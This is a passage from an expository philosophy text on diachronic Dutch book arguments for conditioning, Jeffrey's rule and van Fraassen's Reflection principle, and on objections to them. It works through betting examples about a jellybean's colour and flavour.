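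So far she needs only a list of possible future credences, with no opinion about how likely each is. Skyrms next adds tickets on tomorrow's prices. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if tomorrow's credence in cinnamon is 0.76, and another pays 1 if tomorrow's credence is 0.76 and the bean is cinnamon. Tomorrow either both tickets will be worthless, or the first will be worth 1 and the second 0.76. So today the second must cost 0.76 times as much as the first. This is Reflection, and the expectation principle follows as before. The weights in the average are now her credences about her future credences. Skyrms defends such credences by pointing out that tomorrow will at least settle what her prices are, while nothing may ever settle some propositions about the world.

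The geometry also simplifies the case for Jeffrey's rule that Skyrms had made in 1987 with bets at three times. Plot the credence in red on the horizontal axis and the credence in cinnamon on the vertical one. In daylight the bettor will be at the point (1, 0.9) if the bean is red and at (0, 0.2) if it is not, provided that she learns only its colour. Her credences by candlelight, written P′, must be a weighted average of these, so they must lie on the straight line between the two points:

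P′(C) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P′(R).

This is Jeffrey's rule for the bean. If she is at 0.8 on red but prices cinnamon at 0.6, her price is 0.16 below the 0.76 that the rule requires, and plain tickets are enough to exploit her. By candlelight, the bookmaker buys a ticket on cinnamon from her for 0.6 and sells her, for 0.56, a ticket that pays 0.7 if the bean is red. This costs him 0.04. In daylight, if the bean is red, he sells the cinnamon ticket back to her for 0.9 and pays her 0.7. If it is not red, he sells the ticket back for 0.2 and pays nothing. He receives a net 0.2 in daylight in both cases, so she loses 0.16 overall.

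If she will also learn whether a red bean is glossy, the point at (1, 0.9) splits in two and the line becomes a triangle. Her prices for colour and flavour can then lie anywhere in the triangle without letting the bookmaker guarantee a profit.

### Rigidity is neither enough nor always necessary

Rigidity keeps the bettor on the line but doesn't stop her from moving to the wrong part of it. Suppose her credence in red is 0.5 and she is sure that the look will raise it to 0.8 or 0.9. In either case she will follow Jeffrey's rule, which moves her credence in cinnamon to 0.76 or 0.83. The bookmaker buys a ticket on red from her today for 0.5 and sells her one after the look for 0.8 or 0.9. The tickets' payoffs cancel, so she is certain to lose at least 0.3. Jeffrey's rule can't rule this out because it takes the new credence in red as given. The expectation principle rules it out because it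 requires her present credence to be an average of 0.8 and 0.9, which 0.5 cannot be.

Conversely, a person can satisfy the expectation principle without following Jeffrey's rule on any informative partition. Suppose the bettor considers two looks equally likely, and they would change her credences as follows:

| Bean | Before | After the first look | After the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and cinnamon | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
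| Red, not cinnamon | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Not red, cinnamon | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Not red, not cinnamon | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Each credence in the first column is the average of the two beside it, so the bookmaker cannot profit by trading before and after the look. But the first look multiplies the four credences by 1.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.75, and the second also multiplies them by four different factors. Jeffrey's rule multiplies all credences within a cell of a partition by the same factor. These changes therefore follow the rule only on the finest partition, which has a cell for each of the four possibilities and makes the rule trivial.

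### Why look at all?

Reflection can give a person reason to seek evidence even when she cannot say what form the evidence will take. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision for someone who will condition on it. Expected utility is the average value of the decision's outcomes, weighted by her credences. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note, which according to Skyrms even covers evidence that changes the probability of a proposition without settling it. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people who update by Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms then showed that a version of Reflection was enough, without Jeffrey's rule.

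Suppose the bettor may eat the jellybean or leave it. Eating it is worth 1 to her if it is cinnamon and −1 if not, and leaving it is worth 0. Her present credence in cinnamon is 0.55, so eating it has an expected utility of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and she would eat it. If she looks first, her credence will become 0.76 or 0.34, with equal chances. At 0.76 she will eat the bean, for an expected utility of 0.52. At 0.34 she will leave it and get 0. The average is 0.26, so the look is worth 0.16 to her. A look that could only take her to 0.58 or 0.52 would be worth nothing, because she would eat the bean in either case.

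A graph of each act's expected utility against her credence in cinnamon shows why the value can never be negative. "Eat" is a straight line rising from −1 to 1, and "leave" is a flat line at 0. Her best option at each credence is the higher line, so its graph is flat up to 0.5 and then rises. This graph is convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two of its points never passes below it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of its heights at several credences is at least its height at the average credence. By the expectation principle, the average of her possible later credences is her present credence. So, on average, her best option after looking has at least as high an expected utility as her best option now.

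One more step is needed, and it uses Reflection. The 0.52 is the expected utility she will calculate after she looks. She can accept that figure today only if her present credence in cinnamon, given that her later credence will be 0.76, is also 0.76.

The theorem also requires that the agent expect to choose the best act by her later credences, and that gathering the evidence not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false.

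The result also fails in Jeffrey's 1965 decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A person may take a closed box alone, or take it together with a visible $1,000. An experimenter who predicts such choices fairly well has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the person would take it alone. She offers a free look inside, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. Someone who follows Jeffrey's theory would take the closed box alone if he had not looked. But he knows that after looking he would take the $1,000 as well, whatever he saw, and this would be evidence that the box is empty, so he refuses the look. The problem comes from Jeffrey's account of choice, not from the update rule.

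### Opinions that settle down

If the expectation principle holds day after day, a person's successive credences in a proposition form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the values so far, equals the current one. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example. By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as credences do, approaches a limit with probability 1. A coherent person must therefore be certain that her opinion on any question will eventually settle, though it need not settle on the truth. If every look after the first tells her nothing new, her credence in red may stay at 0.8 for ever, even though the bean is green.

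The standard proof, by the mathematician Joseph Doob, is a kind of betting argument. Suppose someone buys a ticket on red whenever the bettor's price falls to 0.4 or below, and sells it when her price next reaches 0.6 or above. Each completed round of buying and selling earns at least 0.2, and an unfinished round loses at most 0.4. Every trade is fair by her credences, so the expected total gain is zero. The expected number of completed rounds is therefore at most 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, however many days the trading lasts, so her credence that at least a hundred rounds will be completed within any given number of days is at most 0.02.

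Showing that her price will not swing back and forth forever requires extending the result from every finite number of days to an infinite future. This step uses countable additivity, the principle that if the propositions on an infinite list are incompatible, the credence that one of them is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Without it, she could give a credence of at most 0.02 to the hundredth round ending by any particular day, however distant, and still be confident that it will end some day.

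Skyrms notes that coherence requires countable additivity if the bookmaker may place a countable infinity of bets at once. De Finetti's approach suggests allowing only finitely many bets at each time. This leads to a condition weaker than countable additivity but stronger than finite additivity. Under this condition, a person builds her credences about the whole infinite sequence from her credences about the first day and about each later day given the days before it. In *It All Adds Up*, Zabell proves a version of the convergence result using this weaker condition.

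## Objections since the late 1980s: foreseen losses, distrust of one's future self and overlapping evidence

### Seeing the loss coming

A Dutch strategy works only if the bettor accepts the first bets. Isaac Levi questioned in 1987 whether she would, and Maher (1992) developed this doubt into an objection in *Diachronic Rationality*. In Lewis's example, the bettor prices the conditional ticket at 0.9 today but will sell a ticket on cinnamon for 0.7 if she learns that the bean is red. If she knows the bookmaker's strategy, she can work out that buying his two tickets today will leave her 0.1 worse off for certain, so she refuses.

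Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that the bookmaker can still make tomorrow's offer if she refuses today's bets. If she learns that the bean is red, she will think 0.7 a fair price for a ticket on cinnamon and will sell him one. By her present credences, that ticket will then be worth 0.9, so she expects to lose 0.2 if the bean is red. Her credence in red is 0.5, so refusing today's bets is worth −0.1 to her, the same as accepting them. If the bookmaker also pays her a tiny premium on every trade, she will prefer to accept, because accepting involves more trades. She therefore chooses a sure loss that she foresees, because, given what she will do tomorrow, she expects to lose slightly more by refusing.

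The two options still differ in that she may come out ahead if she refuses today's bets, since she keeps the 0.7 if the bean is red and not cinnamon. But the objection assumed that she could refuse and value her position at zero, and she can't. She also can't count on turning down tomorrow's offer, because by then she will think it fair.

Levi's work suggested a further worry, that the bookmaker might be bluffing when he threatens to come back. Skyrms answers that a bookmaker who shares the agent's credences today and updates by conditioning will value the ticket at 0.9 once the bean turns out to be red, so he will gladly buy it for 0.7.

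Skyrms's reply concerns conditioning, but the same calculation works for Armendt's bets. Suppose that P(C|R) will fall from 0.9 to 0.7 whatever the look shows. If the bettor accepts every bet, she loses 0.15 if the bean is red and 0.05 if it is not, for an expected loss of 0.1. If she refuses the bets before the look, she will still sell a conditional ticket afterwards for 0.2 less than she now thinks it is worth, and the ticket has a 0.5 chance of not lapsing. Her expected loss is again 0.1, so foresight does not reduce it.

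Skyrms does agree with Levi and Maher that rationality does not require coherence at any cost.

### Distrusting one's later opinions

The objections to Reflection have proved harder to answer. Van Fraassen's horse-race bets work against anyone whose credence in A, on the supposition that her later credence will be r, is something other than r. Some people have excellent reasons to be in that position. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects several examples:

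- David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure she will take it should not be 99% confident now.
- William Talbott's diner is eating spaghetti and expects to forget it. Later she will remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, so her credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. She should not lower it to 0.1 with the plate in front of her.
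- Maher's magician, Persi, probably knows how a fair coin landed. The listener's credence that he knows is 0.9, and otherwise he will guess. But he is so persuasive that if he says "heads" she will become certain of heads. Her present credence in heads, supposing that he says so, should be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, where Reflection requires 1.

In Maher's best-known case, a person who expects to have ten drinks is sure that she will then be overconfident about her driving. In the oldest case, Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers now regard Reflection as implausible because of such cases.

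If Reflection is false and a betting argument supports it, something must be wrong with the argument, and perhaps with every argument of its kind. Christensen concluded in 1991 that it is not irrational for opinions held at different times to conflict. Suppose one person has credence 0.9 in a proposition and her neighbour has 0.7. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 0.9 and buy one from the neighbour for 0.7, so together they are sure to lose 0.2. Nobody thinks this shows that either is irrational, and Christensen thinks the same applies when one person holds the two credences on different days.

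If that is right, the betting arguments for Jeffrey's rule fail along with the rest. Briggs replies that a person's earlier and later opinions should fit together better than those of two strangers, because otherwise she could not carry out an inference or a plan. The comparison with two neighbours also seems weaker for the bettor in Lewis's and Armendt's arguments than for someone who has merely changed her mind. The neighbours never agreed on a joint policy, but the bettor has adopted a policy and holds it at the same time as the credences it conflicts with.

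This suggests separating what a person plans from what she predicts. The drinker expects to become overconfident but does not recommend it. Maher makes a similar distinction. He holds that rationality does not require reflection, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of credence that violates it. Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are special cases of this principle, so they too are required only under suitable conditions. This principle is a weaker basis for Jeffrey's rule than a general ban on exploitable credences, but the examples of the drug and the drink are not counterexamples to it.

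### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen answered in 1984 with a view he called voluntarism, based on a comparison between stating a credence and making a commitment. Someone who says "I promise, but I may well not keep my word" undermines her own promise, and in his view someone who will not stand behind her future credences does something similar.

By the time of *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the case on bets. He considers a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the forecast overnight. Suppose the forecaster's own manual ensures that the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive. The evening forecast is plainly defective, and one can see this without designing bets to exploit it. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range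 of opinions she thinks she may come to have. This principle also applies to vague opinions, such as "rain is at least twice as likely as not".

It looks much weaker than Reflection, since 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.8 however likely each of them is. But van Fraassen applies it to expectations as well as credences, and this restores the original principle for anyone with precise credences who will know what they are. Take a quantity that is zero unless her later credence in A is r. If it is r, the quantity is 1 − r if A is true and −r if A is false. Whatever her later credence turns out to be, she will then expect this quantity to be zero. The range of her possible later expectations contains only zero, so her present expectation must be zero too:

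(1 − r) × P(A and later credence is r) − r × P(not A and later credence is r) = 0.

Rearranging gives P(A | later credence is r) = r, which is Reflection. The 1995 principle therefore faces the same counterexamples. Someone who is sure she will take LSQ foresees only one possible later credence that she can fly, 0.99, and her present credence lies outside that range.

Van Fraassen answers such cases with a dilemma. If the person will still be in control of her opinions, she should commit herself now to managing them well. His example is a scientist who discovers that materialism in philosophy is due to a dietary deficiency, and that her own diet will be deficient for the next five years. She should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons and to discount any growing sympathy for materialism, rather than predict that she will become a materialist. If she will not be in control, what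 she says under the influence will no more express an opinion of hers than talking in her sleep would, so Reflection has nothing to apply to.

The second half of the dilemma is plausible for hypnosis but less so for a bottle of wine. Van Fraassen admits that the difference between the two is one of degree, and dismisses the ten-drinks case partly because nobody is certain what drink will do to her. His defence has even more trouble with forgetting. He recommends that someone who will forget what she ate on a particular day should then have no definite opinion about it. Yet if she remembers having spaghetti one night in ten, she has good reason to set her credence that she had it that day at 0.1. That opinion is sensible and under her control, but it is still a bad guide for her earlier self, who has the spaghetti in front of her.

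### Reflection as a mark of learning

In 1988 Jeffrey proposed limiting the principle to changes of opinion that the person herself considers reasonable, which would exclude changes caused by drugs or mind-altering worms. Skyrms, and later the philosopher Simon Huttegger, used Reflection to distinguish learning from other changes of opinion. On their view, a person regards a coming change as learning when she is willing to defer to its results, and Reflection expresses that willingness. The drinker who violates it makes no mistake, because she doesn't expect drinking to teach her anything about her driving.

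This can look circular, because if "learning" just means a change for which Reflection holds, it is trivial that people who expect to learn should satisfy Reflection. To avoid this, Huttegger characterises learning by its effect on decisions. A change counts as learning only if the person does not expect it to make her choices worse, whatever choices she faces. This condition reverses Good's theorem and implies Reflection.

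For example, suppose the bettor's credence in red is 0.5, and she knows that a few drinks will raise it to 0.8. Someone will then offer her a ticket on red for 0.65. She will buy it and, by her present credences, lose 0.15 on average, so she would do better to decide now. More generally, suppose her present credence in A, given that her later credence in A will be r, is not r. If a ticket on A is priced between these two numbers and offered only if her later credence is r, her later self will choose wrongly by her present standards.

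The condition about decisions does not mention Reflection, so the argument is not circular in form. But the person still has to judge with her present credences whether a change will be harmless. If she already thinks that a drug reveals which horses will win, the drug meets the condition. She therefore cannot use the principle to decide which sources to trust, only to work out what she is committed to if she trusts one.

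Radical probabilism fits this reading. A radical probabilist can trust the opinions she will form through a sound process, such as careful looking or further thought, and withhold that trust if something disrupts the process. The probability calculus does not determine which processes are sound. She must also make a judgement about this before applying Jeffrey's rule, because the independence condition amounts to rigidity only if she trusts the observation.

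### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs tries to save the betting argument for conditioning while giving up the one for Reflection. Briggs argues that some Dutch books reveal incoherent opinions, while others reveal only self-doubt, a person's suspicion that her opinions are or will become incoherent. For example, it is incoherent to believe a contradiction, but a person who believes that some of her beliefs contradict each other may just be modest.

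To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs takes the bets the person actually accepts and asks how they would turn out in other possible situations, including ones where she would have accepted different bets. The person is incoherent if the bets lose in all of these situations, but she may only be doubting herself if they win in some.

In the horse-race example, if the bettor's credence that the horse will win does not become 1/3, she holds only the three tickets she bought for about 0.783. But those tickets would pay 1 + 1/12, a gain of 0.3, if her credence did become 1/3 and the horse lost. Someone who violates Reflection therefore doubts herself.

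The same reasoning does not excuse someone who fails to condition if, as Briggs assumes with Lewis, she cannot be mistaken about her evidence. If the jellybean in Lewis's example is not red, the bettor makes only today's two bets. These would have gained her 0.2 had the bean been red and cinnamon, but once she has learned that it is not red, situations in which it is red no longer count. The bets lose in all the remaining situations.

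Briggs does not discuss Jeffrey's rule, but the test gives different results for Armendt's arguments. If P(C|R) will fall to 0.7 whatever the look, the bettor makes all three bets in any case, and they lose whatever else is true, so the test shows incoherence. Now suppose P(C|R) will fall only after a look that raises her credence in red to 0.8, and the other look occurs. She then holds the opening ticket and the side bet, which would have gained her 0.16 if her credence had risen to 0.8 and the bean had been red and cinnamon. Unless her own new credences count as evidence, the test shows only self-doubt in this case.

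Anna Mahtani's objection concerns that qualification. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) argues that Briggs's test for coherence is too strict. Suppose the diner who suspects that she may forget eating spaghetti will be offered a bet tomorrow on what she ate. Her answer will show her what her credence is. That credence is then part of her evidence, so by Briggs's rule only situations in which she has it count. She loses money on the bets against her in all of those situations, so the test declares her incoherent. But learning what one's credence is can hardly turn reasonable self-doubt into incoherence.

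Briggs's response, included in an earlier version of the paper, *Diachronic Dutch Books*, was to accept the verdict. On this view, a coherent person must be certain that she will condition, and doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani finds this too strict. Someone who works quickly through a chess position and gets the right answer may be confident of her reasoning without being certain of it, and it would be odd to call her incoherent.

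Mahtani concluded in 2012 that, without a way to tell the betting arguments apart, we should reject all those that involve bets at different times, including the one for conditioning. That would mean rejecting Armendt's and Skyrms's arguments too. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014), she rejects the betting argument for Reflection but leaves open whether the one for conditioning succeeds. The criticism of Briggs's test seems right, but there is still a difference between planning a change and fearing one, and the diner has no plan to forget.

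### When the possible evidence overlaps

The last objection uses the premise that people should avoid Dutch strategies against the update rules themselves. Matthias Hild raised it against conditioning in 1998, and Gallow extends it to Jeffrey's rule.

Let e1 and e2 be two propositions, at least one of which is true. The bettor has credence 1/3 in "e1 only", 1/3 in "e2 only" and 1/3 in "both". She knows that she will learn exactly one of e1 and e2, and nothing stronger. Her credence in e1 is 2/3, so if she learns e1 and conditions on it, her credence in "both" will be (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. If she learns e2, it will also be 1/2. The bookmaker buys a ticket on "both" from her today for 1/3 and sells it back tomorrow for 1/2. Conditioning therefore guarantees her a loss of 1/6.

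Jeffrey's rule leads to the same problem. Suppose that one of two looks will occur, and that each would raise her credence in one of the propositions from 2/3 to 0.9. Her credence in "both" given either proposition is 1/2, and "both" is impossible if either is false. The rule therefore raises her credence in "both" from 1/3 to 0.45 after either look, and she is sure to lose about 0.117.

She also violates the expectation principle, since she knows that her credence in "both" will rise. Moving it to 1/2 today doesn't help, because conditioning will then raise it to 2/3. If she starts at 2/3, conditioning will raise it to 4/5. Hild took this as a conflict between conditioning and Reflection.

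The theorems behind the original arguments remain true, because they assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. Gallow thinks that overlapping evidence does more than limit the arguments' scope. In Gallow's example, an object in a room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and visitors learn either its colour or its shape. A friend truthfully tells one visitor that she will learn "green" or "blue", a second that she will learn "green" or "spherical", and a third that she will learn "cubical" or "spherical". Suppose all three still have the same credences about the object.

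The first and third visitors face partitions, so the betting argument requires them to condition. If the right response depends only on a person's prior credences and what she learns, the second visitor must respond to "green" as the first does and to "spherical" as the third does. But then she will condition whichever she learns, and is sure to lose money. So either it is sometimes rational to be open to a Dutch strategy, or the right response to evidence depends on what else one might have learned. Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, as people usually understand them, do not depend on what else one might have learned. Gallow concludes that the betting arguments cannot support either rule.

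Hild replies, and Miriam Schoenfield agrees, that the bettor should condition on having learned e1 rather than on e1 itself. Suppose that if both propositions are true, she is equally likely to learn either. Her credence that she will learn e1 is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and her credence in "both" given that she learns it is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. This is the same as before, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. The Monty Hall problem has the same structure, because the answer there also depends on how the host chose which door to open.

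Gallow objects that people do not always know exactly what they have learned. Someone who glances at a distant clock without numerals sees roughly where the hand is, but may not know exactly which positions the glance ruled out. The reply is even more awkward for a defender of Jeffrey's rule, because the rule is meant for cases where the bettor has no proposition such as "I have had this look" to condition on.

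Armendt's version of the argument at least correctly excludes this case. Suppose that the two looks are equally likely, even if both propositions are true, and that the bettor trusts them. Her credence that e1 is true and the look will favour it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and her credence that both are true and the look will favour e1 is 1/6. Given e1 and a look that favours it, her credence in "both" is therefore about 0.37, not the 0.5 it is given e1 alone. The independence condition fails, so the argument does not require her to keep that conditional credence at 0.5. If she lowers it to 0.37, her credence in "both" after the look will be 0.37 × 0.9, or 1/3, and she loses nothing. But she can work this out only if she has opinions about which look she will get.
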